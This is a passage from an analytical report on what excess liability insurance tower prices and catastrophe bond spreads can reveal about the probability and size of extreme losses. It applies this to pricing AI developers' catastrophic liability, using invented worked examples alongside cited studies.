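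Insurers of higher layers usually adopt the primary policy's wording. Solway and Rain's *In Search of Excess Coverage* describes brokers building towers from largely standardised follow-form policies. An insurer that adopts the wording can still form its own view of the risk, but it has less of the contract to think through.

When insurers share a layer, one usually leads by agreeing the terms and price, and the others decide whether to take a share. Moody's *Introducing Slipstream* describes how insurers join a slip, the document that sets out the contract, one after another until the cover is complete. Followers may do their own analysis and can refuse a price they dislike. But several insurers accepting the leader's price is weaker evidence than the same number of independent quotes. The eight insurers that shared LA Metro's top layer in 2025 may have made eight separate estimates of an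 extreme loss, or they may all have relied on a single estimate.

Observed prices come only from insurers willing to accept them, because an insurer that refuses a layer leaves no price on record. Woodruff Sawyer's *Mature Company Premium Rates*, a broker's guide to directors' and officers' insurance, says established insurers have been moving down towers in search of better-paid layers, and some have declined deals rather than accept a cheap excess layer.

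### Working out where a price came from

The top layer's price may come from a fresh judgement about extreme loss, a severity curve based on other companies' losses, or the price of the layer below multiplied by a customary factor. Only a fresh judgement adds independent information about this company's chance of an extreme loss. A borrowed curve contains information about the companies whose losses went into it. A price set with a customary factor only reflects the primary insurer's view of smaller losses.

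Comparing price ratios between unlike companies is one way to detect a customary factor. *Evaluating a Commercial Umbrella Rating Plan Using ISO* (Deneen, 2016) gives illustrative figures in which the second $1m of general liability cover should cost about 6% to 28% as much as the first, depending on how hazardous the business is. Deneen's hypothetical insurer charges 18% for the class that needs 28%, so its expected losses there are 55% higher relative to premium than it planned. If a software company and a chemical manufacturer pay the same ratio at every level, underwriters probably aren't estimating their large losses separately. Ratios that differ between industries but match a published table within each one would suggest that underwriters borrowed the curve.

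A buyer can run a more direct test by asking for quotes on the same $100m as one layer and as two. If the total changes a lot, as in Economidis' example, the number of layers is affecting the price more than the probability of loss does. Price changes over time also help. If the primary premium falls after a few years with fewer small claims, and the price of every layer above falls with it, the top layer's price has probably just followed the primary's. A change is more informative if the top layer becomes more expensive while the lower layers stay the same, especially if its underwriter can produce the scenarios behind the increase, though the cause could still be a competitor leaving the market.

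### What insurers of AI risks say they use

Much of the market may price these layers without considering AI specifically. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that act with little or no human oversight) comes from ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies that don't mention agents, and that this risk is largely unpriced. A high layer above such a policy could cover AI losses without its price accounting for them.

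Insurers that sell specific AI cover rely heavily on testing. One example is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines insurance for AI agents with audits and certification (Fortune, 2025). According to VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents*, AIUC bases its prices on tests that try to break a system thousands of times. The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview about the company's approach, explains that the results help insurers price risks with little or no loss history.

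Trout and colleagues recommend that other insurers do the same, treating evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data" and adjusting the price for a system's specifications and safeguards. They argue that agents change too quickly for claims data to stay current, since the length of task an agent can complete doubles about every four months. The report has contributors from the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, but it comes from a company that sells this kind of cover, and it proposes this way of pricing without showing that the market uses it.

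Other insurers use proxies, meaning facts about a customer that are easier to observe than its risk. Testudo, a start-up that insures companies against harm from their generative AI, can quote within an hour. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that the quote uses high-level factors: which company's model the customer has built on, what the customer uses it for, and the nature of the customer's business. Testudo also searches American lawsuits to see where liability arises. DeLucca says insurers typically rate professional liability on revenue, so the price an AI developer pays for that cover might well depend on its sales. The Edinburgh Futures Institute proposes charging by use instead, such as for each decision a system makes, with lower premiums for demonstrably safer systems.

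Testing gives an insurer better evidence of how often a system fails than of how much its worst failure would cost. If a system passes 5,000 independent tests without failing, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,700 attempts under the same conditions. That helps in pricing frequent, modest claims, but it doesn't show how much a failure that injures thousands of people would cost. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* argues that, even for ordinary claims, underwriters still need evidence that test scores predict how often losses occur and how large they are. Scores change with the test set, the model version and the business using the model. The article adds that the data isn't independent when the evaluator is also the insurer.

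Xu (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, tries to get closer to dollar losses by pricing from records of what agents did. On 1,000 records of software tasks, controls based on those records reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. But the worst 5% of software tasks are far less extreme than a liability loss that a company might suffer once in a century.

The AI insurance literature uses scenarios for losses of that size. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by the cyber risk modeller CyberCube, sorts AI events into six families to help insurers anticipate where losses will fall. Trout and colleagues call on reinsurers and risk modellers to develop formal AI catastrophe scenarios, which suggests that insurers had no widely accepted set in July 2026. An underwriter pricing an AI developer's top layer would have to choose the events and their frequencies largely by judgement.

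## How much of a high layer's price reflects expected loss?

However an underwriter estimates a layer's expected loss, the price has to be higher. The top layer of the invented tower has an expected loss of $2.04m a year, so an insurer that sold it for $2.04m would only break even on average while risking $200m. An outsider who treats the whole premium as expected loss will therefore overestimate the risk, and for remote layers the overestimate can be enormous.

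### The parts of a premium

Patrik builds up a reinsurance price from the expected loss, commission, the broker's fee and a margin. In theory, the margin depends on the reinsurer's expenses, how much risk it takes on and how much capacity it provides. A company's own layer can be split in much the same way:

rate on line = loss on line + expenses + cost of capital + charge for uncertainty.

The invented figures below compare the tower's top layer with two more remote layers that have the same $200m limit. The insurer holds $20m of capital against each layer, and its investors want 10% a year, or $2m per layer, above what that capital earns in safe investments. The insurer adds a quarter of the expected loss to the premium because its estimate of that loss might be wrong. Expenses are 15% of the premium.

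| | Top layer | Remote layer | Very remote layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on line | 1.02% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Expected loss | $2.04m | $0.20m | $0.02m |
| Cost of capital | $2.00m | $2.00m | $2.00m |
| Charge for uncertainty | $0.51m | $0.05m | $0.005m |
| Expenses | $0.80m | $0.40m | $0.36m |
| Premium | $5.36m | $2.65m | $2.38m |
| Rate on line | 2.68% | 1.32% | 1.19% |
| Expected loss as a share of premium | 38% | 8% | 0.8% |

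The expected loss of the very remote layer is about a hundredth of the top layer's, but its price is a little under half of the top layer's. The cost of capital stays at $2m because the insurer must still be able to pay $200m if the loss happens, however unlikely that is.

### Why accumulation makes capital expensive

The insurer in this example holds only a tenth of the limit because it doesn't expect all its policies to pay out in the same year. Suppose an insurer sells 100 layers of $10m each, and each has a 1% annual chance of paying its full limit. The expected loss is $10m a year. If the losses are independent, more than five layers would pay out in only about one year in 1,900. Ignoring premiums, $50m of capital would cover the losses in every other year.

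Now suppose that a single event would cause every loss, so all 100 layers pay out together. Each policyholder is as likely to suffer a loss as before, so the expected loss is still $10m, but there is a 1% chance of losing the full $1bn. To be as safe as before, the insurer needs $1bn of capital, or 20 times as much. If capital costs 10% a year, the annual cost of holding it rises from 0.5% of the total limit to 10%.

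Most portfolios fall between these cases, so the capital a layer needs depends partly on what else the insurer has sold. An insurer that also covers many businesses using an AI developer's model might charge more for the developer's top layer, because one fault could lead to claims on all of those policies. An insurer with the same estimate of the developer's risk but few such customers could charge less. A high price may therefore reflect the insurer's exposure to many simultaneous losses more than a high probability that this layer will have to pay.

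### Uncertainty about the probability

Not knowing the probability of a loss can also make a layer more expensive without changing its expected loss. Suppose the insurer of the 100 independent layers thinks the annual chance of loss is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The average is still 1%, so the expected loss is still $10m. But the true figure is the same for every layer, so the overall chance of more than five payouts rises from 0.05% to 0.77%. The insurer would need capital for seven payouts instead of five to be as safe as before.

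*Ambiguity and insurance*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, models an insurer that maximises profit while keeping its risk of ruin acceptably low, given the range of estimates of that risk. A set of policies is ambiguous when the insurer doesn't have a single reliable estimate of the loss distribution. Under general conditions, the insurer needs at least as much capital for a more ambiguous set of policies as for a less ambiguous one.

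Survey experiments suggest that insurance professionals charge extra for ambiguity. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) asked economically sophisticated people, including professional actuaries, to price insurance as buyers and as sellers. When losses were unlikely, both buyers and sellers disliked ambiguity, sellers more strongly. The aversion weakened as losses became more likely, which suggests that the extra charge is largest, relative to expected loss, in the layers least likely to pay.

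*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers about the premiums they would set for ambiguous and uncertain risks. All three groups were averse to both risk and ambiguity, and their premiums seemed to depend on reference points such as the expected loss and the danger of insolvency. An earlier study, *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992), used a questionnaire that asked actuaries to act as consultants to a computer manufacturer. The questionnaire varied whether the probability of loss was ambiguous and also considered correlated risks. The study then compared the answers with economic theory and with the procedures that practising actuaries described.

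In a later American experiment, *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better Than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues asked insurers to price insurance against floods, hurricanes and house fires. Some insurers received a well-specified probability. Others received an ambiguous one, either as a range that groups of experts agreed on or as precise estimates from groups that disagreed with each other. Insurers charged higher premiums when the probability was ambiguous.

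Unlike market prices, these experiments let the researcher change the ambiguity while keeping the stated risk comparable. But the questions are hypothetical, and answering them puts no one's capital at risk. The effect probably has the same direction in AI liability, where experts disagree widely and there is little claims data, but its size is much less likely to carry over from house fires or computer warranties. Dietz and Niehoerster (2019) write that actuaries and underwriters appear to use simple rules of thumb to load premiums under ambiguity, so the charge may depend on which rule a firm uses.

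### The minimum rate on line

In the table of invented premiums, the price can't fall below $2.35m, or 1.18% on line, even if the expected loss is almost zero, because the premium still has to cover capital and expenses. Many insurers set an explicit minimum rate on line.

With a minimum price of 1% of the limit, a $200m layer costs at least $2m a year. One such layer might have an expected loss of $200,000 a year (a loss on line of 0.1%) and another $20,000 (0.01%). If the usual calculation gives a price below the minimum for both, both cost $2m. An outsider can't tell from that price whether the insurer expects to pay the full limit about once in 1,000 years or once in 10,000, only that the expected loss is probably no more than 1% of the limit.

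A minimum rate on line also makes it impossible to estimate the tail index from the layers priced at that minimum. Two neighbouring layers at the minimum have the same rate, so the midpoint method gives an index of zero, as if a loss were just as likely to reach the higher layer as the lower one. The pools that insured American nuclear reactors charged a flat price for their high layers, which creates the same problem.

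Minimum prices vary between insurers and types of cover. Berkshire Hathaway Specialty Insurance's published minimum for professional liability was 0.5% on line, while the Californian water district's last $15m of cover cost 0.30%. If a minimum applied to the water district's cover, it was at most 0.30%. An outsider who doesn't know the minimum might mistake a price set by it for the insurer's estimate of risk.

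### How the loading changes the estimated tail

Even when layers are priced above the minimum, the form of the loading affects what an outsider infers from the prices of two layers. The next table shows the results of the midpoint method for the two upper layers of the invented tower, whose true tail index is 1.

| Loading | Excess layer | Top layer | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62% | 1.02% | 1.01 |
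| 50% of expected loss on both layers | 2.43% | 1.53% | 1.01 |
| 1% of limit on both layers | 2.62% | 2.02% | 0.57 |
| 25% of expected loss on the excess layer, 50% on the top | 2.03% | 1.53% | 0.61 |

The uniform 50% loading cancels out, as before, but the flat 1% doesn't, because it raises the rate on line by a larger proportion for the top layer, where the loss on line is smaller. The estimated index is then ln(2.62/2.02) divided by ln(387/245), or about 0.57.

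With an index of 0.57, doubling the size of the loss reduces its probability by only about a third, instead of half. An outsider who used that index would think extreme losses were far more likely, even though the insurer's view of them hadn't changed. A proportional loading that increases with the layer's height has a similar effect. Wang recommends such a loading, and the ambiguity experiments might lead one to expect it.

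Three prices might be enough to remove the loading. If the flat 1% also applied to the primary layer, the three rates on line would be 3.77%, 2.62% and 2.02%. Subtracting neighbouring rates cancels the flat loading and leaves differences of 1.15 and 0.60 percentage points. Dividing the first difference by the second also cancels any proportional loading and gives 1.92, which is what an index of 1 should give for these layers. An index of 1.5 would give 2.52.

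This calculation is very sensitive to small errors. If competition reduced the top layer's premium by 10%, the estimated index would fall from 1 to about 0.46. The calculation also assumes that every insurer in the tower uses the same loading formula, which is unlikely when different firms price different layers.

### Catastrophe bonds

To measure loadings directly, an analyst needs a price and an estimate of expected loss for the same layer. Liability insurers rarely publish either, but catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of disasters such as hurricanes and earthquakes, often come with both.

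Investors in a catastrophe bond put up cash upfront. If a costly enough disaster happens, some or all of the money goes to the insurer. Otherwise investors get it back at the end of the term. In the meantime they earn a low-risk interest rate plus an extra payment called the spread, which is comparable to a rate on line. A specialist modelling firm usually estimates the expected loss before the sale. The spread divided by the expected loss is called the multiple.

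Bodoff and Gan (2013), in *An Analysis of the Market Price of Cat Bonds*, examined 115 separately priced slices of bonds issued from 1998 to 2008, each covering one type of disaster. They fitted a straight line to the prices:

spread = flat part + multiplier × expected loss.

The table below gives their estimates for the four main groups. The last column gives the tail index estimated from the prices that result from applying each line to the two upper layers of the invented tower.

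| Disaster | Flat part | Multiplier | Estimated index (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, United States | 3.33% | 2.40 | 0.49 |
| Wind, Europe | 1.61% | 2.49 | 0.67 |
| Earthquake, California | 3.78% | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Earthquake, Japan | 2.28% | 1.85 | 0.52 |

If liability insurers used any of these formulas, an outsider who treated prices as expected losses would infer a much heavier tail than the real one. The formulas also give different indices for the same loss curve, ranging from 0.34 to 0.67.

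Bodoff and Gan interpret the flat part as the return that investors require on their capital. It is highest for American wind and Californian earthquakes, where the market already has the most money at risk and another bond adds most to that concentration. In a combined model, the flat part is 3.63% for these peak risks and 1.26% for risks that diversify a portfolio, such as earthquakes in Australia and Mexico. When prices were high in 2006 and 2007, the extra charge for peak risks rose from its usual 1.28 percentage points to 2.31, while the flat part for ordinary risks hardly changed. This pattern fits an explanation based on capital and concentration of risk better than one based on probability alone.

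The multiplier is harder to interpret. Bodoff and Gan suggest that it compensates investors for uncertainty in the modelled loss, but they also consider that investors may have their own estimates, which could differ from the modelling firm's. If investors in American wind bonds believe the true expected loss is twice the published one, most of the 2.40 multiplier is expected loss as they see it. The price would then contain much more information about probability, and less loading, than a comparison with the model implies.

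Prices still follow the models fairly closely. The combined formula explains about 87% of the variation in spreads. Braun (2016), using nearly all catastrophe bond slices launched from June 1997 to December 2012, also finds that expected loss is the most important factor. Spreads also depended on the territory, the insurer that sponsored the bond, the reinsurance cycle and the spreads on comparable corporate bonds. *Pricing in the Primary Market for CAT bonds*, a master's thesis covering 1,087 slices up to March 2020, reports similar influences.

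Even a formula that fits well gives unreliable estimates of expected loss when it is used in reverse and the expected loss is small. With the American wind estimates, a spread of 4% implies an expected loss of 0.28%. But the 95% confidence interval for the flat part runs from 2.38% to 4.27%. If the multiplier is held fixed, the lower end implies an expected loss of 0.68%, and the upper end implies a negative expected loss.

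### Cyber bonds

Hurricane models draw on many decades of storms. Cyber catastrophe bonds may be closer to AI risk, because their models draw on much less history and one failure can affect many companies. Beazley, a British insurer, announced the first cyber catastrophe bond in 2023. The bond provided $45m if claims from a cyber attack exceeded $300m, according to ITPro's *UK insurer announces ‘world-first’ cyber catastrophe bond*.

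Beazley has since sold larger bonds. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2024-1)* (2023) and *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025) give the terms of two of them. The 2026-1 bond has three classes stacked in layers. The table also includes a bond from the insurer Chubb, using Artemis figures for its modelled risk and final price. The multiples are calculated by division.

| Bond | Losses covered | Attachment probability | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
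|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beazley, December 2023 | $500m to $800m | 1.71% | 1.26% | 13% | 10.3 |
| Beazley, December 2025, Class C | $500m to $600m | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| Beazley, December 2025, Class B | $600m to $1bn | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| Beazley, December 2025, Class A | $1bn to $1.4bn | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| Chubb, late 2025 | Total for the year | 1.86% | 1.57% | 8.5% | 5.4 |

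The modelled figures for Beazley's 2025 bond fit the bounds given earlier in the report. Class B's expected loss of 1.31% lies between the 1.81% chance of a loss above $600m and the 0.98% chance of one above $1bn. Its 9% spread is also an upper bound on the chance of a loss above $1bn, but it is about nine times the modelled probability.

The midpoint method gives an index of 1.19 when applied to the expected losses of Classes A and C but 0.53 when applied to their spreads, which shows how much the loading can distort a real tail estimate. The highest layer has the highest multiple, as it would with a large flat loading. A straight line through the three classes has a flat part of about 5% and a multiplier of about 2.8. Three points are too few to put much weight on those numbers, but the distortion resembles the one in the invented tower.

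Some of the loading may have been a premium for novelty. Beazley's 2023 bond and Class B of its 2025 bond have similar expected losses, 1.26% and 1.31%, but investors received 13% on the first and 9% on the second. The rating agency AM Best suggests in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* that this premium has fallen but not disappeared. It adds that sponsors may have won over investors by sharing more about their portfolios and models.

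Executives at Gallagher Securities, which arranged Beazley's bonds, say the premium has gone. Artemis is more cautious in *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded*, which puts the average multiple of the recent cyber bonds at 6.49, compared with 2.44 for the whole catastrophe bond market in the last quarter of 2025. Expected loss could explain part of that gap, since multiples are higher for remote layers, but Artemis says cyber bonds also cost more than property bonds with similar expected losses.

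### From bonds to liability cover

The bond data supports the general conclusion that much of a high layer's price can be something other than modelled loss, but its numbers don't apply directly to an AI developer's tower. Bond investors put up the full limit in cash, whereas an insurer with independent policies can hold much less. Beazley's bonds also exist mainly because losses can accumulate across its cyber business, while a developer's layer covers one company.

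Liability cover can tie up capital for much longer. Geneva Association (2026) lists a $13.75m bond from the reinsurer Hannover Re that pays according to how long a large American cloud provider's service is down. Investors in that bond can find out fairly soon whether they have lost money, while a liability insurer may have to wait years for courts to decide. Holding the $20m of capital in the first example for five years instead of one would raise the cost of capital from $2m to $10m for the same year of cover.

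One early bond did cover high excess liability. In 2005, Oil Casualty Insurance, a Bermuda insurer, obtained $405m of cover for total losses above $300m over three years. Artemis' *Avalon Re Ltd* reports that two explosions eventually brought the total to $314.1m. The bond covered 90% of the excess, so investors lost $12.69m, though they learned this only years later.

The estimate of expected loss changed much sooner. In March 2006 the rating agency Fitch downgraded all three classes after Oil Casualty recorded a large loss from a damaged oil tank. Investors hadn't lost anything yet, but Claims Journal (2006) quotes Fitch as saying that the first loss had changed each class's expected loss. The lowest class would start to pay on the third such loss, so it had become more exposed. A liability bond can have a published price and expected loss, as proposed AI catastrophe bonds would, but the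 expected loss may not stay reliable for long.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates what AI developers would pay for compulsory cover against catastrophic harm. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout, who works at the AI insurer AIUC, thinks a few would offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for about 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with a typical 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance. These prices are indications for a hypothetical product, not premiums that a developer has paid.

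Dividing that range by the multiples on Beazley's 2025 bond (5.1 to 8.5) gives an expected loss of 0.7% to 2.0% of the limit. Using the straight line through the same three classes gives 0.4% to 1.8%. Neither conversion is reliable enough to treat as the insurers' own estimate. If insurers charge more for ambiguity in AI than investors do in cyber, the expected loss would be lower than these figures. Trout also expects that insurers would probably not offer cover much above $500m. That could be because they think a catastrophe is likely, or because they can't put so much capital at risk without knowing the probability.

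## What can capped limits show about losses above the top layer?

The price of the highest layer insurers sell puts an upper bound on the probability they assign to a larger loss. In the invented tower, the top layer's loss on line implies that S(500), the annual chance of a loss above $500m, is at most 1.02%. An outsider who sees only the premium can use the rate on line, which gives a looser bound of 2.68%, provided the premium at least covers the expected loss.

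The bound also holds for every larger loss. A loss above $5bn or $1tn is also above $500m, so the insurer must put the chance of either at no more than 1.02%. But the bound stays at 1.02% however large the loss, so it limits how often a loss exceeds the tower but not how large that loss is.

An insurer's decision to offer cover can be evidence of how it views the risk even if it hasn't calculated a probability. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) describes insurers as accepting a gamble that pays off only if accidents are rarer than a certain rate. It compares them to drivers, whose use of seat belts is evidence of how they view the danger even if they have never worked out the expected costs.

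The bound applies only to the beliefs of the insurer that sold the layer. Other insurers may have declined it because they thought a loss was more likely, and the seller may be wrong. *Terrorism Losses and All* (2012) reports that, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers covered terrorism within ordinary policies for almost no extra premium. Reading those prices as probabilities would have given a bound close to zero.

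### Four curves with the same prices

Suppose four analysts agree on the invented curve up to $500m, including the 0.8% annual chance that a loss exhausts the tower. They disagree only about how large such a loss would be. The first thinks it would be exactly $500m. The second and third think the power law continues, up to a maximum of $10bn for the second and $1tn for the third, with any loss the power law would put above the maximum counted at the maximum. The fourth thinks every loss that exhausts the tower is a $1tn loss.

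| Losses beyond the tower | Top layer's expected annual loss | Average loss when the tower is exhausted | Expected annual loss above $500m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: losses stop at $500m | $2.04m | $500m | $0 |
| Power law up to $10bn | $2.04m | $2.0bn | $12m |
| Power law up to $1tn | $2.04m | $4.3bn | $30m |
| Always $1tn | $2.04m | $1tn | $8bn |

For the two power laws, the expected loss above $500m is the integral of S(x) from 500 to the maximum M, just as for a layer. In $m, this is 4 × ln(M/500). A maximum of $10bn gives 4 × ln(20), or $12.0m, and a maximum of $1tn gives 4 × ln(2,000), or $30.4m. If every loss that exhausts the tower is $1tn, the expected loss above $500m is 0.8% × ($1tn − $500m), or just under $8bn.

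The curves differ only above $500m, so the primary and excess layers also have the same expected losses under all four. If each premium depends only on what its layer might pay, all four analysts would therefore expect identical prices throughout the tower. Removing the loading, however carefully, would not help an outsider choose between the curves.

Combining the price with a maximum loss gives an upper bound on the expected loss above the tower. With a $10bn maximum, that expected loss is at most 1.02% × $9.5bn, or about $97m a year. With a $1tn maximum, the bound is $10.2bn a year. The 1.02% comes from the price, but the maximum has to come from another source.

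The insurer of the top layer has little reason to find out which analyst is right, because its expected payment is the same in every case. It has more reason to if the same event would also cause losses on its other policies. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) point out in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that reinsurance contracts almost always have caps, but that a reinsurer with many contracts on the same source of risk can still suffer a very large total loss. An insurer worried about a $1tn event might therefore charge more for the top layer, but an outsider couldn't distinguish the extra charge from any other loading.

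### Extending the curve with extreme value theory

The usual case for going beyond $500m relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events larger than those in the data. Its most relevant result comes from work by Pickands and by Balkema and de Haan in the 1970s, and concerns how far losses go above a threshold u. For a wide class of loss distributions, as u rises towards the largest possible loss, the chance that a loss above u exceeds it by more than y gets close to

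(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalised Pareto family that Fackler uses to match three layers, with scale σ and shape ξ. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, with index 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the distribution is exponential, and if ξ is negative, losses have a maximum.

The invented curve fits the formula exactly. For a loss above $500m, the chance that it exceeds $500m by more than $y million is 500/(500 + y), which is the formula with ξ = 1 and σ = $500m. If the formula holds above $200m, it also holds above $500m with the same ξ, and σ grows at a known rate as the threshold rises. An analyst who knew that the formula held across the two upper layers could therefore extend the curve as far as needed without choosing a new shape.

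It is hard to know whether this holds, because the theorem describes what happens as the threshold rises but doesn't specify how high the threshold must be. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures for choosing one. If the threshold is too low, ordinary losses distort the estimate of the tail, and if it is too high, too few losses remain to estimate it reliably. Convergence can also be extremely slow. For the normal distribution, ξ is zero in the limit, but at any threshold an analyst could use in practice, the best-fitting value is negative, which wrongly implies that the distribution has a maximum.

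Belzile and Davison suggest using at least about 20 observations above the threshold. The invented company has a 4% annual chance of a loss above $100m, so 20 such losses would take about 500 years. Even then, if the true value of ξ is 1, the large-sample formula for the error in the usual estimate gives a 95% range of roughly 0.1 to 1.9, equivalent to a tail index between about 0.5 and 8. The formula may also be unreliable for so few losses.

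Their worked example uses much more data, with 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova between 1878 and 2016. Most estimates of ξ still change noticeably with the threshold. Estimates of the 100-year rainfall stay fairly constant under one standard method but rise steadily under another as it includes more observations. The 100-year return period is also shorter than the record, whereas a $1tn loss is 2,000 times the top of the invented tower.

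Insurers of high layers are usually in a worse position. As *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011) notes, few or none of their observed losses exceed a very high retention, so the method has to assume that the curve has already converged to the formula. An outsider has no loss data, only three or four prices. If an underwriter set those prices using a Pareto curve, the prices will fit the formula closely, and extending it will only reproduce more of the underwriter's curve.

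### Larger losses with a different cause

Extrapolation also assumes that the largest losses come from the same process as the smaller ones. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) explains that when events of all sizes follow a single power law, they probably share a mechanism, so a great earthquake is just a small one that kept growing. He argues that many systems also produce a few events, which he calls dragon-kings, that are too large to fit the power law because some additional mechanism amplifies them.

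One of his examples is a piece of material under strain. Small cracks release energy in amounts that follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more energy than the largest crack. Even a curve that closely fitted thousands of recorded cracks would badly underestimate the energy of the break.

Another example is the American Nasdaq share index, which falls by 10% in a day about once every four years, or on roughly one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in four million years. But markets have had several crashes of that size within decades, because during a crash one day's fall makes the next more likely. Accurate data on single-day falls can therefore still produce a hopeless estimate of how often crashes happen.

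Adding a second mechanism to the invented tower shows how little of the loss above the top layer would appear in the prices. Suppose the company also has a 0.1% annual chance of causing a $50bn loss, perhaps through a fault in a system that many industries use. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the loss on line of every layer, so the top layer goes from 1.02% to 1.12%. The midpoint method now gives a tail index of 0.94 for the two upper layers instead of 1.01, a difference any analyst would attribute to noise. Extending the curve with that index gives a 0.012% chance of a loss of $50bn or more, but the true chance is about 0.108%, nine times as high. The second mechanism adds $49.5m a year to the expected loss above the tower but only $200,000 to the expected loss of the top layer.

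Extreme value theory could still work above a high enough threshold, but that threshold would have to be where the second mechanism dominates, far above the highest layer with a price. Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. If a company always withdrew a product after the first few hundred serious injuries, losses might stop growing well before the curve suggested.

Researchers disagree about how common dragon-kings are. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) finds that the most severe nuclear accidents appear to form a separate, runaway group. Sornette counts earthquakes among his examples, but *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) says researchers still disagree about whether earthquakes have dragon-kings, and that the evidence is inconclusive in several other cases. Dragon-kings are so rare that they are hard to distinguish from ordinary members of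 a heavy tail. An outsider with only a handful of premiums won't be able to settle a question that statisticians can't settle with long earthquake catalogues.

### The tail index and the largest possible loss

Even if one mechanism produces every loss, the expected loss above the tower depends on the tail index above $500m and the maximum loss, which the prices don't determine. The table below keeps the chance of a loss reaching $500m at 0.8% and changes only the curve above $500m, so every entry is consistent with the same prices.

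| Tail index above $500m | Maximum $10bn | Maximum $100bn | Maximum $1tn | No maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $19m | $52m | $117m | Infinite |
| 1 | $12m | $21m | $30m | Infinite |
| 1.5 | $6.2m | $7.4m | $7.8m | $8m |
| 2 | $3.8m | $4.0m | $4.0m | $4m |

The expected loss in $m is 4 × ((M/500)^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), for a maximum M and an index α other than 1. If the index is 2, the maximum hardly matters, because losses near it are very unlikely. If the index is 0.7, raising the maximum from $10bn to $1tn makes the expected loss six times as large.

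Indices across this whole range occur in practice. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published estimates, including 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and for nuclear accidents, 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. The Swiss insurance regulator sets standard values between 1 and 2 for most types of major damage. There is no comparable estimate for AI developers' liability, and it isn't clear which of these figures would be the best substitute.

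Using the tower's own prices to estimate the index brings back the problem of loadings. A flat loading of 1% of the limit, an ordinary charge for capital, reduced the estimated index of the invented tower from 1 to 0.57. With a $1tn maximum and the same 0.8% chance of exhausting the tower, that error raises the estimate of expected losses above the tower from $30m to $235m a year, almost eight times the correct figure.

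No real loss can be infinite, since there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this but argue that models with an infinite mean often fit the data better, and that imposing a bound can give varying or even misleading results. In the invented tower with an index of 1, every tenfold increase in the assumed maximum loss adds $9.2m a year to the expected loss above the top layer, and the prices give no basis for choosing that maximum.

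Taleb and Cirillo study this case, in which a maximum exists but is so large that nobody has observed a loss near it. Below the largest observed loss, a curve with the maximum and a curve without one are practically indistinguishable. They propose a formula for the expected loss that reduces the tail smoothly as it approaches the maximum, instead of cutting it off. For the invented tower with an index of 1, the formula gives about $10m a year with a $10bn maximum and $28m with a $1tn maximum, compared with $12m and $30m in the table. The size of the maximum, which the analyst still has to supply, therefore matters much more than the method of imposing it.

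Some risks have a sensible maximum. Taleb and Cirillo mention the world's population for war deaths and a firm's capitalisation for its own losses. A cap based on capitalisation is useful to shareholders, but it doesn't limit the harm to the public, which can be far greater than the company is worth.

### Why the tower stops where it does

The prices show little about the size of losses above the tower, and the tower's height may not be a reliable substitute. A company that buys $500m of cover may not think its worst realistic loss is around $500m.

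Old figures suggest that an organisation's liability cover can fall far short of the largest losses it could cause. *More on Insurance and Catastrophic Events* (Solomon, Whipple and Okrent, 1978) compared the cover of large American organisations with the liability from the worst accidents imaginable. It estimated that a large aircraft crashing into a full stadium could create a liability of $20.3bn. Pacific Southwest Airlines had $100m of cover, and Pan American had between $200m and $250m. For the collapse of one proposed Californian dam, the estimate was $1.05tn if a million people died and each death cost $1m, or $250bn with a lower value per life. The cover figures came from private conversations and the paper calls them "somewhat questionable", but the gap is far too wide for errors in them to explain.

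A company has a good financial reason to stop buying insurance well below its worst possible loss. Suppose the invented company can pay at most $2bn in claims above its tower. Under the four curves, its expected annual cost above $500m is zero, $6.4m, $6.4m and $16m, while the total expected annual loss above $500m is zero, $12m, $30m and $8bn. The people it harmed bear the difference. The company's expected cost is the same under the two power laws, so it has no financial reason to care whether its largest possible loss is $10bn or $1tn. The insurer of the layer below $500m has no financial reason to care either, and only the company and that insurer agree the price.

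Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, applies the same reasoning to AI developers and recommends compulsory insurance partly because a company's ability to pay limits its liability in practice. He adds that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. If he is right, a developer might buy a short tower because it takes extreme losses less seriously than its competitors do, even though its actual risk is no lower.

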